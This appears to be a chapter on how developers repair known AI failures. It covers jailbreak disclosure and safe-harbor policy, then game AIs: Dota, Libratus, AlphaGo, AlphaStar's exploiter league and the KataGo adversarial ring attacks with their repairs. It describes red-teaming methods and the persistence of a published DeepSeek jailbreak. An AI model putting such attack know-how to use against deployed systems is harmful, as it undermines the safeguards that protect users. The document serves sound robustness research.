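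Finders also take a legal risk, because showing that a safeguard fails may mean breaking the company's terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* explains that leading companies' terms prohibited outside safety research, so finders risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor, a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith. By Piao and colleagues' figures, about one in five vendors offered some version of this promise in 2025.

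The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. But a lawyer at HackerOne, another bounty company, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the policy does not necessarily cover all research on AI. On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbor for good-faith AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue the finder, and to support the finder if somebody else does. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* notes that adopting it does not change which systems a programme covers, so a finder may be safe from a lawsuit but have no one willing to act on the report.

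Flaws that several vendors share get lost most easily. One jailbreak may work on many companies' models, and a company that builds its product on someone else's model may be unable to repair the flaw. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so the finder has to fill in a separate form for each developer. Their system, FLARE-AI, has six required questions and can send one report to several developers, agencies and databases at once, though they have not yet measured whether this leads to faster repairs. A developer may also leave a published failure unrepaired. In *Security Stress Test*, a report from the research group FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in May that a published jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model still worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

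## Repairs that worked in games

Games are a good place to compare ways to repair a known failure, because the score shows whether a change made the program stronger. OpenAI widened the training of its first Dota program to cover an item missing from its earlier training. Libratus's developers computed replies to bets that the poker program's plan left out. DeepMind got rid of AlphaGo's known delusions by improving how the program learned. It later trained a StarCraft program against permanent opponents used only to find flaws.

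### Widening what training covers

In August 2017, before it built OpenAI Five, OpenAI had a program that played one-against-one Dota 2. In this version, each player controls one hero and wins by killing the other hero twice or destroying a tower. Players also buy items for their heroes, and a planned set of purchases is called an item build. The program learned by playing against itself, but OpenAI let it use only a few dozen builds, so its training included no others.

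OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes how Pajkatt, a professional player, found a gap in the program's training. On August 7, Pajkatt lost two games to the program but won one by buying a magic wand, an item that restores health, unusually early. Pajkatt baited the program into a fight, healed partway through and won. The program was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but no training opponent had carried a wand so early.

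OpenAI added Pajkatt's build to the list of permitted builds and continued self-play so that the program could practise against early wands. The program beat Arteezy, a top professional, 10–0 on Wednesday and Sumail, whom OpenAI describes as the top one-against-one player, 6–0 on Thursday.

These scores don't show how much the new build helped. The program had also trained generally for several more days, and OpenAI had improved a separate part that handles the moves before the two heroes meet. OpenAI reports no rematch with Pajkatt and no game in which someone tried the early wand again. After losing 6–0, Sumail played Wednesday's version and won two games out of three. The extra day of training may have made a large difference, but Sumail had also just had six games to study the program.

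OpenAI fixed another problem that week without a new build. In a test on Wednesday afternoon, the latest version lost a lot of health in the first wave of fighting. The team considered going back to an older version, then noticed that the program played superbly afterwards. It had learned to take early damage because this lured copies of itself into attacking too eagerly. More self-play fixed this, because the copies learned to counter the tactic. Arteezy was due at four o'clock, so the team used Monday's version for the first wave and the new version for everything after it, and finished joining the two with twenty minutes to spare.

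Self-play could correct the baiting because each copy was free to bait and to punish baiting. OpenAI's list kept both copies from buying a wand early, so no amount of self-play could correct the weakness against wands, and the repair had to come from outside.

OpenAI also set the program up at The International, the Dota tournament held that week, where people played more than 1,000 games trying to beat it by any means. Three kinds of trick worked:

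- Some players got the program's creeps, the computer-controlled soldiers that march towards the enemy, to chase them as soon as they appeared. Dozens of creeps ended up following the player around the map, and the program's tower eventually fell.
- Others bought two items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, that made their hero much faster than the program's at the start. This gave them a quick first kill, after which they needed only one more.
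- A few very skilled players killed the program's hero almost at once by landing three to five spells in quick succession.

OpenAI thought it could fix all of these much as it had fixed the wand. This is clearly true of the two items, which can be added to the list as another build. It is less obvious for the creeps, because no list of items will make a training opponent run around the map with dozens of creeps behind it. Someone would have to write an opponent that does this, or reward a copy of the AI for trying it.

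OpenAI did not expect such fixes to be enough for the full game, which has five heroes on each side. It wrote that in the full game these issues "aren't exploits at all", presumably because odd purchases and straying creeps are part of ordinary play. The system would have to cope with strange situations it had never seen.

If each player has 30 possible builds, a two-player match has 30 × 30 = 900 combinations, few enough to practise them all. A ten-player match has 30^10, or about 590 trillion, even without counting the choice of heroes. Widening the training is therefore a good repair when a failure comes from one thing that the developer can identify and switch on, such as a missing item, but a poor one when people can always try another combination. OpenAI made such a repair for a missing item within days.

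### Adding the missing branches

A poker program has the same difficulty with bet sizes that the Dota program had with items. Libratus plays heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game. Players can bet any whole number of dollars up to $20,000, so the game has about 10^161 decision points. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Libratus* that the program first solved a reduced game with about 10^12 decision points, which treats similar hands as the same and allows only a few bet sizes. This solution is called the blueprint. If an opponent bet an amount that was not in the blueprint, Libratus could round it to a nearby amount that was.

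Rounding a $101 bet to $100 does little harm. But Brown and Sandholm point out that the best reply to $150 is probably quite different from the best reply to either $100 or $200. Suppose the pot holds $100 and an opponent bluffs with a worthless hand. If the opponent bets $200, the program can make bluffing unprofitable by folding two times in three, because the bluffer then wins $100 twice for every $200 lost. If the opponent bets $150 and the program rounds this up to $200, it still folds two times in three. Each bluff then earns 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $150, or about $17 on average, and an opponent who notices can keep doing it.

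Brown and Sandholm measured how rounding affected a program's exploitability in a small version of poker, where they could compute exploitability exactly. They left one of the three possible bet sizes out of the program's plan. With rounding, the program's exploitability was 1.465 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand). When the program instead solved the rest of the hand afresh for the exact bet, its exploitability was 0.119 big blinds per hand.

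Libratus calculated a new strategy during the hand from the third of the four betting rounds onwards, and sometimes earlier. In the first two rounds it mostly followed the blueprint, because so much of the hand was still to come that a new calculation would have been very rough. The blueprint contained many bet sizes for these rounds, so the rounding errors were small, but a strong opponent could still find them.

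In January 2017, four professionals who specialised in heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em played Libratus for 20 days. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and they split another $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of the four, so they had good reason to use whatever worked. Every night the program went through the bets from that day's first betting rounds and selected new bet sizes to compute replies to, based on how often the professionals had used each size and how far it was from the nearest size in the blueprint, the program's precomputed strategy.

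Multiplying how often the professionals used a bet size by its distance from a known size gives a rough idea of how sizes were chosen. A size they used 500 times, but only $2 from a known size, scores 1,000. One they used twice, $80 away, scores 160. One they used 200 times, $40 away, scores 8,000 and would be chosen first. The team chose three sizes a night because its computers could typically solve that many to reasonable accuracy in 24 hours. In the morning, Libratus added the sizes whose calculations had settled. At that rate, it could add no more than about 60 during the whole match.

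The professionals therefore reported failures without meaning to. When they often used a bet far from any in the blueprint, they had probably found a weakness there or were at least looking for one.

Earlier game programs usually used such records to model an opponent's habits and exploit them. Sandholm explains in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* that this tends to make the program exploitable too. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper against someone who favours rock works only until that player switches to scissors. Libratus instead computed replies meant to be hard for anyone to exploit. If one professional's bets exposed a gap, the new reply would also work against a new opponent, which is why Brown and Sandholm call these fixes "universal".

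Libratus normally included a standard bet size beside the new one in its calculation, so that it did not assume opponents would always choose the new one. A riskier version left out the standard size. Libratus used that version's results only if the opponent did choose the new size most of the time, and Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that this could be seen as exploiting the opponent.

Libratus won by 17,640 big blinds over the 120,000 hands, an average of 0.147 per hand, and beat each of its four opponents. If the hands were independent, luck alone would produce such a result about once in 5,000 matches. Brown and Sandholm do not measure how much of the win came from the nightly additions, but they tested other parts of the program against Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier poker program. The blueprint alone lost by 0.008 big blinds per hand, with a margin of error of 0.015, and the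 blueprint with fresh solving won by 0.063, with a margin of 0.028.

No match compared Libratus with and without the additions to its blueprint, and it might well have won without them. The professionals were also adapting, so even a daily rise in the program's winnings would not have shown whether the additions helped. The team would have needed a second match between similar opponents and a copy that kept its first-day blueprint.

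Adding a branch leaves the rest of the strategy unchanged, whereas retraining can spoil behaviour that was fine before, as when RoBERTa-Large began to rate strong opinions about immigration as neutral. However, adding a branch requires an exact description of what is missing, such as a bet size, and a way to calculate the right answer without asking anyone, both of which are rare outside games.

### Learning more instead of patching

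AlphaGo's delusions, misjudgments that could last for tens of moves, had no exact description. In a Reddit Q&A, David Silver recalled that it was "always very tempting" to deal with them by giving the program more knowledge of Go.

One such patch dealt with ladders in Go. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and stones far away can decide whether the group escapes. The original AlphaGo received the result of a hand-written ladder search along with each position, which helped it only with ladders.

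Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, had no such help and learned entirely from self-play, beginning with random moves. Silver says early in training it sometimes played ladders out across the whole board, even when it was already quite good at the rest of the game. In the games the team analysed, the fully trained program correctly read every ladder that mattered.

AlphaGo Zero chose each move by searching through possible continuations, guided by a neural network. The search usually found a better move than the network would have picked alone. The network then trained to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game, which improved the next round of searches.

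The network may rate a group of stones as safe when the opponent can capture it. The search may find the capture a few moves ahead and lower the estimate. If the search misses it too, the program may lose the group and the game, and the network learns to associate such positions with losing. In both cases, the mistake helps produce training data that corrects it.

The AlphaGo team had collected 100 positions that gave the program delusions. In *Playing With, and Against, Computers* (Communications of the ACM), Silver reports that AlphaZero, a later version that also learned chess and shogi, judged all of them correctly without special training. The team also restarted the training from new random settings, and the program fixed the same delusions in roughly the same order, so the perfect score probably wasn't luck.

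However, this test only replayed positions that another program had misjudged. Suppose the old program misjudges one position in a thousand, and the new program misjudges just as many, but different ones. The new program would still have about a 90% chance of getting all 100 positions right (0.999^100), so it could look cured while having as many delusions as before.

AlphaZero was probably better than that. If repeated training runs fix the same positions in the same order, some positions must be harder than others for any program of this kind, and a program that masters the hard ones has probably mastered many similar ones. But Silver wrote that optimal play is infeasible, "so there will always be weaknesses". Newly trained attackers later beat KataGo, a Go program that learned in much the same way.

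Improving the learning process makes most sense when a program has many failures that nobody can describe well and that seem to share a cause. It requires a reliable training signal. Silver advises relying on trial-and-error learning to correct its own errors, which is reasonable in Go because the final score is always right. This approach also takes time, so a team with a match next week may have to patch the program instead. AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days, and DeepMind published its results more than a year after the match with Lee Sedol.

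### Keeping opponents whose job is to find flaws

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own forces. DeepMind's announcement *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that the AlphaStar program beat the professionals TLO and MaNa 5–0 each in private matches. On January 24, the day of the announcement, MaNa played it again in a live game and won.

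According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), AlphaStar built many units called Stalkers, and MaNa won with careful scouting and a powerful army of Immortals. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, adds that MaNa exploited the program's blatant failure to manage its units sensibly.

Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss. The first is that this version of AlphaStar had to move a camera around the map as a human does, whereas the earlier versions saw the whole map at once. The second is that it had trained for only 7 days, half as long as the versions that had beaten MaNa. The third is that all the versions had flaws that a good player could exploit, and MaNa had finally found one. Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the short training mattered most, but a single game isn't enough evidence to be sure.

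The earlier 5–0 scores were not strong evidence against hidden flaws either, because TLO and MaNa met a different version of AlphaStar in every game, so a trick they found in one game might not have worked in the next. In a post that Fortune (2019) quotes, TLO defended MaNa's play by saying how difficult it is to face an unfamiliar opponent that plays nothing like a human.

#### Why self-play can go in circles

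Strategies in StarCraft can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Immortals do well against Stalkers, Stalkers can shoot down flying Void Rays, and Void Rays do well against Immortals, which can't shoot at aircraft. A program that trains only against its current self can cycle through these strategies, and it may forget how to beat each one it leaves behind. DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post, from October 2019, describes this as an agent "chasing its tail". The usual remedy is to keep old versions and play against all of them, but the program then wastes many games on opponents it already beats every time.

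*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, compares four ways of choosing opponents in a simplified setting with one map and one of the game's three races. The Elo column measures overall strength, and the last column gives the program's win rate against its most difficult past version, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
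|---|---|---|
| Current self only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, the hardest most often | 1273 | 70% |
| Half current self, half hardest past versions | 1540 | 71% |

The first and last programs have almost the same rating. A lead of 21 Elo points means winning about 53% of games. But the program that trained only against itself usually had an earlier version that beat it in most games.

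Go programs seem to suffer less from cycling. AlphaGo Zero did not train against a store of old versions, and Silver attributes its stability to search. In the same Reddit discussion, Thomas Anthony, who had been working on a very similar algorithm, suggested that a program without search first learns to steer towards positions that its copy plays badly, and only later learns that good play would have saved the copy. In his account, a program that searches ahead can find the good reply before it starts to rely on the trick. AlphaStar played without search, so it needed another protection against cycling.

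#### Giving the hardest opponents more games

DeepMind stored copies of its programs as they trained, and called the collection the league. The program that it wanted to improve, the main agent, met the stored players in proportion to how much trouble they gave it:

chance of meeting B = (1 − w_B)^p / sum over all stored players C of (1 − w_C)^p

Here w_B is the main agent's win rate against player B, and p controls how strongly the hardest opponents dominate. Suppose the league has three players and p is 2:

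| Main agent's win rate | (1 − win rate)² | Share of games |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 28% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 71% |

The shares change as the main agent learns. If it raises its win rate against the third player from 0.2 to 0.6, that player's share falls to 38% and the second player's rises to 60%. An opponent the main agent always beats gets no games.

The weighting matters most when an exploit is rare. Suppose the league has 900 players, and the main agent wins 95% of its games against 899 of them but only 10% against the last. Its average win rate is still 94.9%. If it met all the players equally often, it would face the last one in one game out of 900 and could do very well while ignoring it. With the weighting and p = 2, it would face that player in about 26% of games. However, the weighting may favour an opponent that is too strong for the agent to learn anything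 from. When a main agent was struggling, DeepMind switched to the weight w × (1 − w), which favours opponents of about the agent's own level.

#### Exploiters

The weighting helps only if some player in the league has found the flaw. DeepMind therefore added programs to look for flaws. One of these programs, a main exploiter, starts by imitating human players and trains only against the main agents. When it beats them in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league stores a copy of it. The exploiter then starts again from human play, which makes it more likely to find a different flaw next time. If it wins less than 20% of its games, it spends half its time practising against older and weaker versions of the main agents.

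A league exploiter trains against all the stored players to find strategies that none of them can beat. An exploiter does not have to be a good all-round player. DeepMind compares it to a friend who practises with a player to expose that player's weaknesses.

The main agents played 35% of their games against their current selves, 50% against the weighted league, and 15% against past main exploiters and old main agents that they could no longer beat. For each of the three races, DeepMind trained one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, and gave each the same amount of computing power. Three quarters of the computing power therefore went to exploiters, which would never play a public match. After 44 days the league held almost 900 players.

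Vinyals and colleagues measured how much the exploiters helped, again in the simplified setting. Main agents that trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. A lead of 284 points corresponds to winning about 84% of games. This is good evidence that the exploiters helped, and Libratus's nightly additions lack a comparison like it. Permanent opponents are worth training in a game like this, where each strategy has a counter and a program can score millions of games without human help. They are harder to justify for a single known failure, which a developer can add to the training directly.

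#### What the exploiters missed

The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the human players on the game's official ladder. It played under anonymous accounts against opponents the ladder assigned, and in the last round of tests it played 30 games with each race. An opponent therefore had little chance to study it and return with a plan to beat it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play. In DeepMind's October post, MaNa says he can still spot some of its weaknesses.

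Late in training the main exploiters had less success, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. The exploiters could also have become worse at searching for weaknesses. However, the main agents did increasingly well against separate test opponents that followed particular human strategies, which supports the view that they became more robust, but only against the strategies tested.

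League training can leave serious weaknesses that the exploiters fail to find. For *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league with less computing power and trained it for 10 days. The exploiters gradually lost the ability to counter the main agent, but the main agent still won only 1% of its games against its most difficult opponent from either its own league or a rival league the researchers had trained. The researchers suspect that free exploration stops finding weaknesses once the main agent is strong, because an exploiter that starts from human play is unlikely to find a winning strategy by chance.

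They also point to replays DeepMind published in which Grandmasters, players in the top tier of the ladder, easily beat the original AlphaStar with uncommon strategies. One was the Cannon Rush, in which a player builds cannons near the opponent's base very early in the game. AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively, so it was slow to respond. According to DeepMind's January post, fast cannon attacks were popular early in the first version of the training league, but the programs later abandoned them. That league did not train the final AlphaStar, but its history suggests how a strategy can fall out of use among programs and still work for a human.

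Huang and colleagues used human strategies to guide their exploiters' search. They grouped about 121,000 recorded human games by opening and picked 193 strategies. Half of the time, an exploiter had to learn a strategy that the main agent could not yet carry out properly. Another 30% of the time, it started as a copy of the current main agent and refined one of that agent's most successful strategies. It searched freely the remaining 20% of the time. Huang and colleagues also trained their programs to predict what the opponent was building and rewarded them for useful scouting.

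After 10 days, the new main agent won 44% of games against its hardest opponent from the two leagues, compared with 1% for the rebuilt AlphaStar. Its average win rate was 84%, compared with 70% for the rebuilt AlphaStar. These figures don't apply to DeepMind's own AlphaStar, which trained for 44 days with far more computing power. The directed exploiters and the scouting changes both contributed to the gain.

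Huang and colleagues then let humans play the same program repeatedly, which the ladder tests had not done. After the program had trained for 50 days, three professionals played it 20 times each, in two sessions a week apart, and could watch replays between games. The program beat one of them 12–8 and drew 10–10 with each of the other two. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that could beat it continually. But the program took an early lead over all three, so the two who drew level must have won most of their later games. Twenty games each were too few to tell whether they would have gone on to win reliably.

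## Testing a repair with new attackers: the Go program KataGo

AlphaZero correctly judged the 100 positions that had misled AlphaGo, but that was only a replay test. A fuller test of a repair has five parts:

1. Replay the known failures.
2. Try variants, such as the same trick in another corner or with a larger group of stones.
3. Let a fresh attacker search, with a stated budget. The budget should cover the attacker's time or computing power, its access to the system and what it started from.
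4. Look for unrelated failures. An attacker that starts from the old exploit tends to find more of the same, so another attacker should start from somewhere else. The repair may also have created a weakness of its own.
5. Check ordinary performance, for example by playing the repaired version against the old one.

The free Go program KataGo is a good case for all five. Its developer, David Wu, repaired a serious weakness in public, and the researchers who had found it kept attacking the repaired versions.

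### The rules that matter

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, normally can't be captured, because an enemy stone placed in either eye would have no liberties.

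A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the rules relevant here, players score a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty intersection that only their stones surround. A rule called superko forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position, which prevents endless loops of capture and recapture.

Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's December 2023 network needed only 64 visits to play better than any human.

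### Passing too early

Wang and colleagues trained attackers by having them play against a fixed copy of KataGo. An attacker could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but had no access to the network's internal settings. The first successful attacker took about 20 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Against KataGo playing without search, it won 99.9% of its games by getting KataGo to pass.

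The attacker took one corner and scattered a few stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. Two humans would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these games didn't allow for this, so an empty area that touched stones of both colours counted for neither player. KataGo passed anyway, the attacker passed too, and the game ended with the attacker ahead. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo predicted after its last move that it would win by about 135 points on average, but it lost by 86 one move later.

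KataGo made this mistake even though it had trained on these computer rules and the researchers had switched off the features that make it follow human custom. This counts against some people's suspicion that it was only following that custom. The researchers could state the mistake exactly, so they repaired it with a handwritten rule that KataGo may pass only when it has no legal moves left outside territory that is certain to remain its own. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games of a replay test.

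The patch seems to have weakened the program slightly. The patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one without search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. Wang and colleagues call the two about equally strong, but two equally strong programs would produce a gap as large as either of these in fewer than one in 50 such 1,000-game matches. The patched program also keeps playing long after a game is decided, which frustrates human opponents, and the researchers later described a vulnerability that the patch had introduced.

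They then trained a fresh attacker against the patched program, and it found a much more serious weakness.

### Rings of stones

The new attacker places a small group where KataGo is likely to surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the researchers call a cyclic group. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills its liberties. KataGo usually has a long time in which it could save the ring, often by capturing the small group inside, and even a player with a few months' experience might see how, but KataGo plays elsewhere. It typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

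This attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. More search helped KataGo in eight of ten positions where it had gone wrong at 1,600 visits, with 500,000 visits being enough to find a correct move. But the attacker adapted to deeper search by setting its traps earlier. On average, KataGo's last chance to save the ring came about six moves before the capture at 1,600 visits and about eight moves before it at ten million. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

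Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and a co-author of the study, learned the attack from the game records. Playing without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team had set up. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat another program, Leela Zero, with the same attack, and other players have since used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

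Pelrine's wins showed that a person could describe the failure in words and cause it at will. They also showed that exploiting the weakness did not require a particular sequence of moves or access to KataGo's network.

### Wu's diagnosis and repair

Wu suggested that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information mainly between neighbouring points on the board. Suppose each stone in a group adds its liberties to a running total and passes the total to the next stone. If the group is a line with five liberties, the total reaches five at the far end and stops. If the group is a ring, the total returns to where it began. Because the network doesn't track which stones it has already counted, it adds the same five liberties again, reaching ten, then fifteen, and so rates a ring that is about to die as very safe.

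Wang and colleagues found some support for this. They took positions with a ring and broke the ring by changing one or two stones, without changing which groups could survive or what the best move was. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions completely differently. Inside the network, a few of the 256 channels in the 26th layer also responded very differently to the two positions. These results show that the ring matters, but they do not prove that double counting is the cause.

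Large rings are also very rare in normal play, so self-play had given the network little training in counting their liberties. In mid-December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's training so that about 0.08% of its self-play games began from positions with such rings. He had spent several hours choosing the positions by hand, including contrasting pairs such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. As Go players online reported other kinds of ring, he added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

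### Testing the repair

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, reports that in the replay test KataGo's repaired network of May 2023 beat the original attacker in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94%) without search. With 1,600 visits of search, it won all 400 games.

Wu still thought the network was probably "still quite exploitable". Most of the improvement was in positions close to the final capture, he wrote under the name lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread on a Go forum. He expected the learning to "propagate backward" over time. The network first learns that a ring with one liberty left is lost, and each later stage of training lets it recognize the loss a few moves earlier. Until it can do so early enough, a player who makes the capture inevitable well in advance can still win.

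Tseng and colleagues had trained an attacker against a different repaired program. It also made rings, but of another shape, so its games against KataGo's network of December 2023 test whether the repair covers variants. Although it had never trained against that network, it won 66% of its games against the network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. A year of training on rings had therefore not taught the network to handle rings in general.

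#### Fresh attackers

New attackers did even better. Wang and colleagues trained their original attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired networks. Tseng and colleagues repeated this with two later networks. The table gives the results from the final versions of the studies. The last column compares the total computing power used for the attacker, including the earlier attacker it was developed from, with the total used for KataGo.

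| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
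| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The shares in the last column show that someone with far fewer resources than KataGo's volunteers could find a reliable exploit. They don't show that the attackers defeated a defence with ten times their resources, because most of KataGo's training went into playing Go well and only a tiny part of it into rings.

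Wu repaired KataGo again between December 2023 and May 2024. The researchers had given him the positions that the new attacks produced, and he added them to the training in February 2024. The retrained ring attack's win rate then fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack's fell from 91% to zero in 200 games at 512 visits. This was an excellent result on a replay test. But after another 293 GPU-days of training, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo, an attacker that built larger rings won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits.

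Pelrine copied these attacks too, but with more difficulty. *Positional adversarial training*, a page of annotated games, reports that more than 20 attempts at the retrained ring attack failed before he beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits. He finally won by making the decisive move also threaten to capture other stones. The larger ring was easier, and he beat the same network on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

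#### The gift

The gift attack, which the table lists against the December 2023 network, exploits a weakness unrelated to rings. Most attackers started from an attacker that already built rings, and they kept building them. For the gift attack, Tseng and colleagues started from an early version of the original attacker, saved before it had learned to use rings.

KataGo adds a stone next to one it already has inside the attacker's area, and the attacker captures both. Normally KataGo could capture one stone back, but that would recreate the position from before it added the stone, which the superko rule forbids. The attacker uses its extra move to make a second eye, which saves a large group that should have died. KataGo had trained with superko, and its network receives a list of the moves that superko forbids. Adding the stone would not have helped KataGo under other rules either.

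This exploit stops working at around 1,000 visits, because a deeper search usually detects the danger. Pelrine succeeded with it against KataGo at one visit but failed at 256 and 512. The repair for rings probably did not cause this weakness, since Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions. The weakness was already there, but the attackers had found an easier way to win.

#### Ordinary strength

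Wu's repair seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play little, if at all. Tseng and colleagues estimate that, at 64 visits, the December 2023 and May 2024 networks both play better than the highest-rated human in history. They could not measure any loss exactly, because nobody trained a second KataGo for the same time without the added positions. A large loss would be surprising, since rings appeared in only a few tenths of a percent of games.

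### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Wu trained mostly on positions he had chosen by hand. Tseng and colleagues tested whether repeated practice against the attackers themselves would work better. They trained KataGo's June 2022 network with 18% of its games against the ring attacker and the rest against itself. Once it had learned to win, they trained the attacker to beat the new version, then trained the program again, and continued this way for nine rounds. This resembles AlphaStar's league of exploiters on a much smaller scale.

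In every round, the program soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the attacker it was practising with, and it still beat the attackers from earlier rounds. But the ninth attacker, trained after the last repair, won 59% of its games against the program at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. This attacker had used 26% as much computing power as the program, counting the earlier attackers on both sides.

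The researchers also trained two attackers that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. One is called the atari attacker because it leaves many of its stones in atari, where the opponent could capture them on the next move. KataGo's ring in these games includes several bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. Normally an opponent can't cut a bamboo joint, because if it plays at one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays at the other. The attacker threatens to cut a joint when the ring is almost out of liberties. KataGo connects the joint, which fills one of the ring's last liberties, and loses the entire ring. It could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari.

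The atari attacker won 81% of its games at 512 visits with only 5% of the program's computing power, but 4% at 4,096 visits. A second attacker, which begins by passing several times, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The nine rounds had therefore made the program harder to beat when it searched deeply, at least for attackers that were not used in those rounds.

The method weakened the program slightly in ordinary play, though it remained well above human level. With 4,096 visits each, the original network beat the new version in 66% of their games. The researchers had expected some loss of strength because they devoted a much larger share of the training to the attackers than Wu did.

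#### When an attacker fails

The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did badly against the versions they were meant to beat, even when those versions used a modest search of 16 visits. The ninth attacker could beat every version of the program, including those three, at 4,096 visits. The researchers conclude that the earlier attackers had probably got stuck refining a poor idea. If the project had ended before the ninth attacker, a report could truthfully have said that a new attacker had trained for 862 GPU-days, equivalent to more than two years on one GPU, without finding a reliable exploit.

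Developers therefore need to state the budget of a failed search for attacks, but that isn't enough. The original ring attacker also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against KataGo playing with deep search. Before relying on a failed search for attacks, a developer should run several from different starting points.

### A different kind of network

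If rings fool KataGo because its network passes information between neighbouring points, a network that doesn't work this way might not be fooled. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and lets every patch exchange information directly with every other patch. At 32,768 visits, the program played at about the level of the best humans, and a version with 65,536 visits won two of its three games against professionals.

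The transformer also failed on rings. At 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of games to an attacker that had trained against it for 409 GPU-days, and Pelrine found it easier to beat than any of the other repaired programs. At 512 visits, it even lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it and plays worse than human amateurs. In one position on a small 11 by 11 board, Black was winning, but the transformer at 512 visits estimated White's chance of winning at 80%. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2%.

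The attacker and its predecessor had used 4.7 times as much computing power as the transformer, which had trained for only 563 GPU-days. The transformer may be slightly more robust than a convolutional network of the same strength, and a much deeper transformer might do better. But the failure is clearly not limited to convolutional networks. In the discussion under *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the researchers add that convolutional networks whose layers covered a wider area did no better.

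The network could still be counting liberties twice, since a transformer might learn the same shortcut. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because two copies that both judge rings to be safe never exploit the mistake.

### An opening that stayed fixed

The method that failed to fix KataGo's weakness to rings did fix another weakness. Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger is a notoriously complicated corner opening, and in some variations a player must find unusual moves or fall behind. Early versions of KataGo misplayed it. Wang and colleagues report that Wu corrected this by adding a large collection of its variations to the training, and that players can no longer use the opening to beat KataGo consistently.

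The transformer was an accidental test of this repair. Tseng and colleagues trained it much as Wu trains KataGo, but without his collection of special positions. In the first game, Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, played the Flying Dagger, and the transformer went wrong and never caught up. The researchers asked Li to avoid that opening in the second game, and the transformer won. Two games are weak evidence about either player's strength, but the weakness reappeared in a program trained without the added positions, as we would expect if those positions had fixed it in KataGo.

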